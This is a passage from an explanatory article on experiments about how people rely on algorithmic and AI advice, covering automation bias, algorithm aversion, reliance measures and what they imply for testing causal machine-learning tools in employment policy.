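# How algorithmic recommendations change human decisions: the experiments, and what they imply for testing causal machine learning in policy analysis

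## What the experiments compare and how reliance is measured

In algorithm-assisted decision-making, a computer produces a prediction or recommendation from data and a person then decides what to do. Judges see scores for a defendant's chance of reoffending, child-protection workers see scores for the families that callers report, and staff in employment offices see forecasts of how long a client will stay out of work. The person can err by following incorrect output or ignoring correct output. Psychologists, computer scientists and economists have run experiments on both errors, and their results often seem to contradict each other. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers compared and how they measured reliance.

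### One training place and three kinds of output

Suppose an official in an employment office has one place left on a training course and four unemployed clients who want it. The official is trying to get as many people as possible into work within a year. The ministry's analysts could offer quite different kinds of statistical help.

They could send a regression table, the typical product of traditional statistical analysis, which here means a model whose form the analyst chooses and can read. One row might give the coefficient on training as −0.08, with a standard error of 0.02. This means that people who took the course were 8 percentage points less likely to be out of work a year later than similar people who did not. The standard error measures how far that figure would typically move from one sample to another. The rows for age, schooling and months out of work show who tends to stay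 unemployed, but they show who gains from the course only if the analyst has added terms that let the effect of training differ by age or schooling. Without those terms, the official learns that the course works on average but has to guess who gains from it.

The analysts could instead show the official a risk score, which is a prediction of what will happen to a person. For example, one client might have an 85% chance of being out of work in a year and another a 20% chance. The scores are easy to read and they rank the clients by risk, but they contain no information about training.

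The screen could instead show an effect estimate for each client, such as a 2-point reduction in the chance of unemployment for one and a 20-point reduction for another. These estimates come from causal machine learning, a family of methods that adapt machine learning to estimate the effects of an intervention, often separately for different kinds of people. The best-known is probably the causal forest, which combines many decision trees that split people into groups with different responses. It is usually a black-box model, meaning that nobody can summarise its workings in a form a person can follow, so an official who sees "20 points" cannot trace how the client's record led to that estimate.

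### Why high risk does not imply a large benefit

Economists and statisticians describe effects with potential outcomes. In the notation of *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023), each person has an outcome $Y(1)$ with the intervention and an outcome $Y(0)$ without it. The effect on that person is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. Nobody can observe this difference, because each person either receives the intervention or does not.

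What data can reveal is an average. The average treatment effect, $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$, is the mean difference a programme makes across a population. The conditional average treatment effect is the mean difference for people with given characteristics $x$:

$$\tau(x) = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x]$$

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the average treatment effect as the mean of these conditional effects. Even when an effect estimate appears next to a client's name on an official's screen, it therefore estimates the average effect for people whose records resemble the client's.

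Estimating either average requires a randomised trial or the assumption that the analysts have recorded everything that influences both who gets the course and who finds work. If caseworkers had always sent their most motivated clients, simply comparing people who took the course with people who didn't would overstate its effect, because motivated clients are more likely to find work anyway.

A risk score estimates only $E[Y(0) \mid X = x]$, the expected outcome without the intervention. The intervention's expected effect is the difference between $E[Y(1) \mid X = x]$, the expected outcome with it, and that estimated quantity. The invented numbers below show how much leaving out $E[Y(1) \mid X = x]$ can matter.

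| Client | Chance of being out of work in a year, without the course | With the course | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder, 58, three years unemployed, injured back | 85% | 83% | 2 points |
| Shop worker, 34, eight months unemployed | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Clerk, 45, five months unemployed | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Nurse, 29, one month unemployed | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

The average reduction is 8 points, as in the regression table. An official who gives the place to the client with the highest risk score picks the builder and gets a reduction of 2 points. Choosing by lottery would give an average reduction of 8 points, and choosing the client with the largest effect would give 20. The official who follows the risk score does worse than a lottery even though the score is perfectly accurate, because it predicts each client's risk and the official needs to know how much the place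 would reduce that risk.

Athey and colleagues analysed text and email reminders that encouraged community-college students in New York to renew their applications for financial aid. In the 2017 trial of 25,167 students, reminders raised the share who filed by the deadline by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers also estimated the results of reminding only half the students. Choosing the half least likely to file on their own would have raised filing from 36.5% to about 38.5%, which is worse than choosing at random. Choosing the half with the largest effects estimated by a causal forest would have raised it to 41.2%. Students who were very unlikely to file were probably also hard to persuade with a text message.

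In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) used data from five randomised trials, including one of a job training programme, to compare targeting people by risk with targeting them by estimated treatment effect. In most of the trials, people at higher risk gained more on average, though effects varied widely in ways that risk did not explain. When Sharma and Wilder gave their model some of the outcomes in advance so that it could estimate effects accurately, targeting by effect clearly did better, even for a policymaker who gives extra weight to the worst-off. But most of the trials had not collected enough data to estimate effects that accurately.

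Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, argue that outcome predictions can identify whom to treat better than effect estimates do, because outcomes are easier to predict. This can happen, for instance, when effects are small and correlated with outcomes. The financial-aid trial partly supports this. A simple model that tied effects to each student's predicted chance of filing captured about 75% of the gain from reminding everyone, compared with 68% for the causal forest. The forest also exaggerated the differences between students, scoring between roughly 0.55 and 0.79 on a calibration test where perfect estimates would score 1.

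An official who lowers a 20-point estimate towards the average of 8 may be behaving sensibly. In a test of officials, counting every departure from the estimate as an error assumes that the estimate is good.

### Terms for the errors and the tendencies behind them

Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one that would have improved the decision. Both terms describe decisions that a researcher can count, not the reasons for them.

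One possible explanation for over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information, and so adopt its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI system when correcting them took extra work, and also when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI.

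Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of a human's, even when the algorithm is more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) observed that both experts and laypeople often do this with forecasts. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give the same advice more weight when people believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow algorithmic advice mainly when it agrees with one's existing beliefs, such as stereotypes. An official who accepts low scores for immigrants but overrides high ones would appear moderately reliant if all the decisions were counted together.

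The same person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, because automation bias concerns how much checking someone does and algorithm aversion concerns whose advice they prefer. An official might accept two hundred scores on a busy afternoon without opening a file, notice the system make a bad mistake the next morning, and ask a colleague instead for the rest of the month. The official's average reliance on the system over the year might still appear about right.

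Trust is also distinct from reliance, so questionnaire answers about trust are weak evidence about behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of how people use AI advice, points out that people can report high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them, while others may distrust a system and still have to use it.

### Two answers from each person, and the weight of advice

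Most of these experiments use a procedure that psychologists call the judge-advisor system, in which a participant gives an estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used this two-stage design or a longer version of it. The first estimate is needed because, if a person gave only one answer and it matched the advice, a researcher could not tell whether the advice had changed anything.

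For numerical answers the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Suppose the official first guesses that 100 of this year's trainees will find work, sees a model's forecast of 140, and settles on 110. The weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. It would be 0 if the official had stayed at 100 and 1 if the official had adopted the forecast.

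The formula can give values below 0 or above 1. If the official moves away from the advice, to 95, the result is −0.125, and if the official overshoots to 150, it is 1.25. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) follows common practice and sets such values to 0 and 1 respectively. When the first guess equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined. Advice that confirms an opinion therefore drops out of the data, even though it may well make the person more confident.

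A bigger limitation is that the weight of advice doesn't measure whether the person should have moved. The official's move from 100 to 110 has a weight of 0.25 whatever the true figure is. If 130 trainees find work, the move cuts the error from 30 to 20, and moving further would have cut it more. If 100 find work, the same move creates an error of 10 where there was none. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the same distinction between describing how far people rely on advice and judging whether that reliance is appropriate.

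In some experiments, theory indicates how far participants should move towards the advice to be as accurate as possible. Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314 people. For the best accuracy, participants should have moved about halfway towards the person's estimate and all the way to the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's. They relied more on the algorithm than on the person, which is called algorithm appreciation, but they also under-used the algorithm by more. Saying only that people preferred the algorithm would be accurate, but it would mislead readers about where participants lost accuracy.

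### Switching, following, and whether the advice was right

When the decision is a yes or a no, researchers count matches instead of measuring distance. The simplest count is the overall follow rate, which is how often the final decision agrees with the advice. It is nearly useless alone. For example, suppose two officials each decide 100 cases with a system that is right in 80 of them. One follows the system in all 80 cases where it is right and in none of the 20 where it is wrong. The other follows it in 64 of the 80 and 16 of the 20. Both have a follow rate of 80%, but the first official gets all 100 cases right and the second gets only 68 right, fewer than the 80 that always following the system would have produced.

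Splitting the follow rate by whether the advice was right separates those two people. But it can still count someone who would have reached the same answer unaided. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) therefore report two measures in *Knowing About Knowing*. The first is how often people end up agreeing with the system, and the second, the switch fraction, is how often they adopt its advice after first disagreeing. They note that reliance isn't clear in cases without an initial disagreement.

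Here is an invented set of 100 yes-or-no decisions, again with advice that is right 80 times.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer matches the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 8 |

The final answer matches the advice in 79 cases, but that count overstates reliance because it includes cases where the person agreed with the advice from the start. The person disagreed at first in 42 cases and switched in 21 of them, a switch rate of 50%. The person switched in 18 of the 30 cases (60%) where right advice contradicted a wrong first answer, and in 3 of the 12 (25%) where wrong advice contradicted a right one. Final accuracy is 77%, above the 62% the person managed alone and slightly below what the system would have scored alone.

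The amount of over-reliance in this table depends on how it is measured. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only switches to wrong advice after an initial disagreement, which gives 25%. The older approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice. That adds the 8 cases where person and system made the same mistake independently, so over-reliance rises to 11 out of 20, or 55%, while under-reliance falls from 40% to 15%. Because the two measures give such different figures for the same behaviour, comparing a figure of one kind with a figure of the other can mislead readers about which group was more gullible.

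Denominators are a problem in published work too. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy and 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After a first answer, participants usually saw a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, Kahn and colleagues report that the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and rejected right advice in 45.1%. For the cadets, the figures were 3.9% and 44.4%. Both groups therefore appear to make both errors, and the cadets appear to do better only on over-reliance.

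Those percentages are shares of all trials, but the advice was wrong in only about half of them. When it was wrong, the public followed it an estimated 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, based on a statistical model. These rates are roughly double the shares of all trials.

The 45% is even harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only easy rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. For the cadets, that should leave about 260 trials, but the published total is 516, which is close to the number of easy rounds with AI advice of any kind. If that total includes trials where correct advice confirmed a correct first answer, many of the "rejections" are cases where there was no contrary advice to reject. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may fail to switch because they are confident in their first answer, not because they distrust the system.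 The experiment is decent evidence that cadets resist wrong advice better than their civilian peers, but much weaker evidence of how common algorithm aversion is.

The two-stage design also has drawbacks. Officials usually see a score as soon as they open a file, and people who have already written down an answer may feel bound to defend it. The design also misses cases where an aid fails to flag a problem and the user doesn't notice. Showing the advice from the start is more realistic, but the researcher then needs a separate group without advice to learn what people would have decided alone. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited novices, so the evidence on these measures comes mostly from people with no professional stake in the task.

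All of the split measures require someone to know the right answer, which is easy for aircraft silhouettes. It is harder for risk scores, because a client with an 85% score who finds a job does not show that the score was wrong. For an estimated effect on one person, even the later outcome doesn't reveal the right answer, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can instead invent cases whose true effects they set in advance. They can also check estimates for groups rather than individuals, as Athey and colleagues did when they sorted students into quarters by estimated effect and compared reminded with unreminded students within each quarter. Or they can score people against the best decisions anyone could make from the same information.

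### What the advice is compared with

Whether an experiment can show that the algorithm affected participants' decisions depends on what the other participants saw. Follow rates of 60% for right advice and 25% for wrong advice are not enough on their own to show this.

If the comparison group saw no advice, the experiment measures the effect of providing the aid. In the invented table, the aid raised accuracy from 62% to 77%, which is mostly what a ministry needs to know when deciding whether to buy the system. This comparison can't show whether it matters that the advice came from an algorithm, because the same recommendations in a note from a colleague might have raised accuracy just as much.

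If the comparison group saw human advice, the experiment can measure whether the source matters, provided the advice itself stays the same. Logg and colleagues had people guess a man's weight from a photograph and then showed everyone the figure of 163 pounds. The weight of advice was 0.45 when the label credited an algorithm and 0.30 when it credited earlier participants. Both labels were true, since the algorithm averaged other people's guesses. In the study by Kahn and colleagues, the public switched in 12.1% of cases after AI advice and 11.1% after human advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants who followed a wrong AI recommendation in that study may therefore have been showing a general willingness to take advice rather than a specific response to automation.

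"Human" can also mean the participant, which changes the result a great deal. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus in a task about airline traffic. Of those choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. Confidence in the algorithm was practically the same in both groups, so the 22-point gap came from how people regard their own judgement. Researchers who ask people to choose between an algorithm and themselves can easily mistake this effect for aversion to algorithms.

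An experiment can also show the comparison group a different kind of statistical advice, which tests whether people treat algorithmic output differently from ordinary statistical results. Suppose officials accept a wrong estimate from a causal forest in 40% of cases. If a second group accepts the same estimate equally often when it comes from a regression, the problem is how officials read numbers generally, and safeguards aimed only at machine learning would not address the errors they accept from regressions. If the second group accepts it in only 20% of cases, something about the forest makes officials more likely to accept the wrong estimate.

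To identify what caused a difference in reliance, an experimenter has to consider carefully how the groups differ. One design keeps the number and layout fixed and changes only the name of the method, which isolates the effect of officials' beliefs about the source. Another gives one group a real regression table and the other a screen of individual estimates. This is closer to the choice a ministry faces, but it changes the level of detail, the visible workings and the name of the method at the same time. A regression that reports only an average effect of 8 points also gives the official no specific estimate for the builder or the shop worker. For a fair test, the analyst would have to add terms for age and time out of work, so that both groups receive an estimate for each client.

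## Flight-simulator experiments on following a faulty computer aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), an early experiment on automation bias, psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students use a simple flight simulator. Half the students had a computer aid that was usually right but failed at moments the researchers chose, and the other half had no aid. The instruments on the same screen were always correct, so anyone who checked them could avoid the error.

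### The simulated flights

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes in detail the procedure of what is evidently the same experiment, since the number of students and the error rates match. Eighty undergraduates took part for course credit, half with the aid and half without. Each used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred on the symbol for their own aircraft, which took constant attention. They also had to press one button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and another whenever one of four gauges entered its red zone. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who was looking elsewhere could miss the chance to respond.

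For the aided group, messages in one corner of the screen announced these events and recommended what to do. The eight flights lasted a little more than an hour in total and included 100 events. The aid gave the right message for 88 of them and no message for six. For the other six, it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

The experimenters warned the aided students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and told them that all the other instruments were 100% accurate. So when the aid and the instruments conflicted, the correct response was to follow the instruments. Every student in the aided group recalled afterwards that the instruments were accurate.

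### Errors of omission and commission

An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the aid did not flag it. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid without checking other information, or despite information that contradicts it. The aided students missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events without a message, while the unaided students missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students obeyed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions. Only one of them obeyed none, and 23% obeyed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported the same three rates from the 1999 paper.

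The unaided group missed only 3% of the same events, so nearly all of the aided group's 41% omission rate came from having the aid. Without this comparison, the 41% might only have reflected the difficulty of handling a joystick, a map and four gauges at once. Judging by Skitka's test statistic, the comparison covered only 64 of the 80 students, but a gap this wide is unlikely to depend on the missing 16.

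The 65% error rate has no such baseline, because participants without the aid had no instructions from it to follow. No group received the same prompts from a person, so neither error rate can establish Skitka's conclusion that automation bias is unique to automated settings.

The aid nevertheless improved the students' overall scores. The table below combines Skitka's published averages with figures that follow from them by subtraction.

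| What the aid did | Events | Average score with the aid | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right message | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no message | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid increased correct responses by about 11 when it was right and reduced them by about 6 when it failed, for a net gain of about 5. If students behaved the same way with a worse aid, the gain would disappear once the aid failed on roughly a fifth of events, but they would probably notice the failures and start checking more. The calculation also treats every event as equally serious, although in a real aircraft one missed engine fire would matter more than many missed map markers.

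### Why people stop checking

In an interview with Aviation Today, Skitka pointed to people's liking for shortcuts. If the computer is nearly always right, checking the gauges seems like wasted effort. The article gives three more explanations. People tend to work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and they may treat the computer as another member of the group. They may also feel less responsible for a task they share with it, or defer to it as an authority that knows better than they do.

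The aid announced 94% of events, but the aided students estimated on average that it had announced only 81%. They still relied on it when it failed, so overrating the aid doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Any attention they saved by not watching the gauges didn't improve their joystick tracking, which was no better than the unaided students'.

A questionnaire that 39 students answered after the flights provides some evidence for shared responsibility. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" had made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But someone who had relied on the aid for an hour would naturally describe it that way afterward.

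Misplaced attention could explain the omissions in particular. A student who watches the message corner instead of the gauges will do well on the 88 events with a correct message, but will have no prompt to check the gauges when no message appears. A student who receives a wrong instruction at least has a chance to check it against the gauge.

Skitka then tried several remedies on another 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Skitka told some students that they could check the aid's messages, told others that they must, and taught others about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction. Explaining the errors lowered the share of wrong instructions that students obeyed to 43%, from 64% among those told only that they could check. Neither requiring students to check nor showing "Verify" made a significant difference,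 and no remedy reduced omissions.

Working in pairs didn't reduce either kind of error. This fits with social loafing, but it isn't a clean test of it, because the experimenters also gave the second student 75 multiplication problems to solve.

### Holding people accountable

If people check less because they feel less responsible, making them answer for the result should make them check more. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this on students. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors.

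A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students an aid for identifying targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who had to account for their performance.

The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested accountability demands like those airlines make on pilots of highly automated aircraft and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments. Pilots already answer for their decisions at work, so an experimenter's reminder may add little,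 and the same could be true of ministry officials.

### Student samples and staged failures

The students had ten minutes of practice, no professional reputation to protect and no passengers, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often trained staff would make the same mistakes. But training doesn't seem to remove the problem. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

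Another limit is that the students' aid failed 12 times in about an hour, much more often than real aids usually do. When failures are rarer, people have less reason to keep checking. They would make fewer errors in total but might miss a larger share of the failures. A child-protection worker who has seen hundreds of plausible scores may likewise be checking less carefully when a wrong one appears. Each student also faced only six failures of each kind, too few to show much about how individuals differ.

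### Pathologists who changed a correct judgement

More recent experiments have tested whether people also defer to faulty AI aids. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recruited 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again, this time with estimates from an AI system that was highly accurate on about half of them. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

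Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In the 560 judgements made with AI, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The researchers report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%.

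This 7% is a share of all cases, like the percentages that Kahn and colleagues reported for cadets, so the rate at which wrong AI estimates overturned correct judgements must be higher than 7%. It is not comparable with the 65% from the flight simulator, which covers only occasions when the aid gave a wrong instruction.

The study also had no group that judged the images twice without AI. Estimates of tumour cells by eye are known to be inconsistent, and an expert who first says 24% might easily say 27% two weeks later. Some of the 38 reversals and some of the 29 corrections may therefore have had nothing to do with the AI.

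With AI, the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to about 12. This could happen even though the 38 harmful reversals outnumbered the 29 corrections, because many estimates can improve without crossing the 25% line. The experts also seem to have been somewhat selective about when they followed the AI. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of that difference could again come from inconsistency, since an expert whose first estimate was unusually bad would tend to do better on a second look.

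Time pressure didn't change the number of harmful reversals, which was 19 both with and without the countdown. But the experts' average error in those cases was about 28 points with the countdown and 19 without. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, much like the military cadets who resisted wrong advice. Relying less on the AI protects against bad estimates but can also mean ignoring good ones.

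### Fewer "I don't know" answers

A person who isn't sure can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could consult an AI model, and in the last experiment its answer appeared automatically. In three of the experiments, the researchers also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and left their pay unchanged when they declined.

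| Experiment | Participants | Declined, no payment: without AI → with AI | Declined, with payment: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI on request | 314 | 36% → 6% | not tested |
| Stored AI answers on request | 310 | 44% → 3% | not tested |
| Same, with confidence ratings | 812 | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| Same, with payment reminders | 843 | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| AI answer shown automatically | 853 | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

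The drop appeared in every experiment, whether or not participants had asked for the advice. Without payment, participants answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it, so the AI must have led some participants to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence without payment was 30 out of 100 among people without AI and 76 among people with it.

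The researchers deliberately chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so these figures don't measure whether AI advice is useful overall. The choice was sensible for studying deference, because if the advice had usually been right, following it would have been reasonable, and a fall in "I don't know" answers would not have been a sign of over-reliance. But the fall in accuracy was largely a result of that choice. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5, the models often answered correctly, though all of them failed on the hardest question. Constantin (2026) reported the results for a general audience in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, and a reader who saw only that headline could easily think it applied to AI advice in general.

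The participants' willingness to answer also made sense given their confidence. Under the payment rule, someone with a probability $p$ of being right expects to gain $0.10p - 0.10(1-p)$ dollars by answering, which is positive whenever $p$ is above one half. Paid participants with access to AI rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100 on average. Answering would have been the right choice if that rating had been an accurate probability, but they mistakenly believed the AI, and only 17% of their answers were correct.

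Payment made participants more careful. Paid participants asked the AI for help on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for unpaid participants. In the next experiment, the averages were 4.5 and 5.3. Across the three experiments, payment raised the share of correct answers among people with AI by 5 to 7 percentage points. This resembles the effect of accountability on Skitka's students, but the stakes were tiny, and most people with AI still answered nearly every question.

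The film experiments are also a weaker test of automation bias than the flight simulator. Skitka's students ignored accurate instruments in front of them, whereas the film participants had only their memories, unless they looked the answers up elsewhere. No group in the film experiments saw the same wrong answers credited to a person, so the fall in "I don't know" answers may not be specific to AI.

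## Forecasting experiments that found both aversion to algorithms and preference for them

The students in Skitka's flight simulator relied too much on a computer, but psychologists who study forecasting have mostly worried that people rely on computers too little. Their concern is that simple statistical formulas have a long record of matching or beating expert judgement.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies, on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and concluded that formulas forecast better than people. Robyn Dawes later gathered evidence that even simple linear models beat experts at clinical diagnosis and at predicting graduate students' success. In 2000, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formulas did about 10% better on average than human judges, and beat them far more often than they lost. If that record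 holds for a given task, people who reject the formula can expect to lose accuracy.

Experts were sceptical of Meehl's findings about them. Logg and colleagues note that anecdotes about such scepticism were for decades the main evidence that people distrust formulas.

### Watching a model make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on when people reject a model that forecasts better than they do. The paper uses "algorithm" for any evidence-based forecasting rule. Participants were told that the model was a sophisticated statistical model that "thoughtful analysts" had built from the same kinds of data participants would see. The term "algorithm aversion" therefore comes from experiments on statistical models, and the descriptions participants read did not mention machine learning.

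In the first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. For each real former applicant, they saw eight facts, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast the person's rank on a measure of later success. The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result each time, another watched the model's 15 forecasts, another did both, and the last did neither.

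Before ten more forecasts, every participant had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count toward a bonus for all ten. Each forecast that counted earned $1 if it fell within 5 percentiles of the truth.

The model forecast more accurately than participants did, but still not very well. Its average error was about 23 percentiles, compared with 27 for participants. It would have earned an average bonus of $1.78, which means that it came within 5 percentiles of the right answer only about 18% of the time, compared with 14% for participants. People who watched the model practise therefore saw it miss by more than 5 percentiles on most forecasts.

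People who had seen the model make forecasts were much less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen themselves do worse. Seeing their own errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts. The same pattern appeared in two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 people, who ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. It also appeared when 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and those of a participant from the first experiment, so hurt pride can't be the whole explanation.

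Judging by the test statistics, the effect was much weaker in the airline task, where the model made only about half as much error as the participants. People may be less averse to a model when its advantage is large, though the two tasks differ in other ways too. In the admissions task, about a third of those who saw both their own results and the model's had matched or beaten the model over the 15 rounds, so it was reasonable for them to choose their own forecasts. But among people who had seen the model do better, the effect remained significant in three of the four experiments that tested it.

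Participants' expectations help to explain the reaction. In the larger airline experiment, people with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true figure was 6. People who had watched it expected about 15, which was closer to the truth and still more than they expected to get right themselves. Many of them nonetheless made the mistake of choosing their own forecasts. Among people who rated the model likelier than themselves to make a perfect prediction, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform chose it, and 55% of those who had seen its mistakes still did.

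### Letting people adjust the forecast

If people dislike being stuck with a model's mistakes, letting them correct its forecasts might make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this with forecasts of high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. They told participants that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. In a laboratory experiment with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

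A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far they could move the forecasts.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share choosing the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Adjusting a forecast by 2 percentiles can do little to reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles. People seem to have wanted some control over the result, and a small amount was enough. In a supplementary experiment, people were also more willing to use a previous participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so the wish for control is not specific to algorithms.

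The benefit also persisted after people received feedback. In another experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts with the model, learned how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. In an early manuscript of the paper, Dietvorst and colleagues report that 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model then chose to rely on it entirely, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it unaltered. People who could choose limited adjustment in the second round also made smaller errors than those who could choose unlimited adjustment.

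A tight limit on adjustments makes sense only if the user knows little that the model doesn't. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments made forecasts more accurate but their small ones were unnecessary. An official who has just learned that a client lost their childcare may have good reason to move a forecast by 30 points, and a 2-point limit would prevent that.

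### The same advice with two labels

Logg and colleagues extended their photograph experiment, which presented identical advice under two labels, to tasks that depend more on taste. Participants again gave the advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm.

| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, "algorithm" | Weight of advice, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
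| Forecast songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess the weight again, with one other participant as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Another 52 people could choose which adviser to hear from in the photograph task, and 75% picked the algorithm. Yet when Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, the researchers expected human advice to get 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice. These researchers were recruited largely through a judgement and decision-making society's mailing list. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers had cited the 2015 experiments as proof of a general aversion to algorithms, although those experiments tested how people respond after seeing a model err.

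The advice was identical, but people may have judged its quality differently depending on the label. They may reasonably have assumed that an algorithm drew on more data than one other participant had. The extra weight they gave the algorithm would then reflect a sensible guess about accuracy, and it might disappear if they knew that both sources were equally good.

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 members of the public with 70 professionals who worked in US national security. Both groups guessed the weight from the photograph and gave probabilities for three events, including whether Britain would formally start leaving the European Union by July 2017. The public again relied more on advice from the algorithm than on advice from people. The professionals relied little on either, so they were resisting advice in general. The more experienced pathologists who relied less on AI estimates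 may have been doing the same, but that study had no human advice for comparison.

With human advice the two groups forecast about equally well, but with algorithmic advice the professionals did worse than the public sample. This is weak evidence that experts' resistance to algorithms makes their forecasts less accurate. The result rests on three events, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong. It put the chance of sanctions over a cyber attack at 12%, and the sanctions came two days before the deadline. The professionals were also older than the public sample and almost all men, so something other than expertise may explain the difference.

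### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the designs are side by side.

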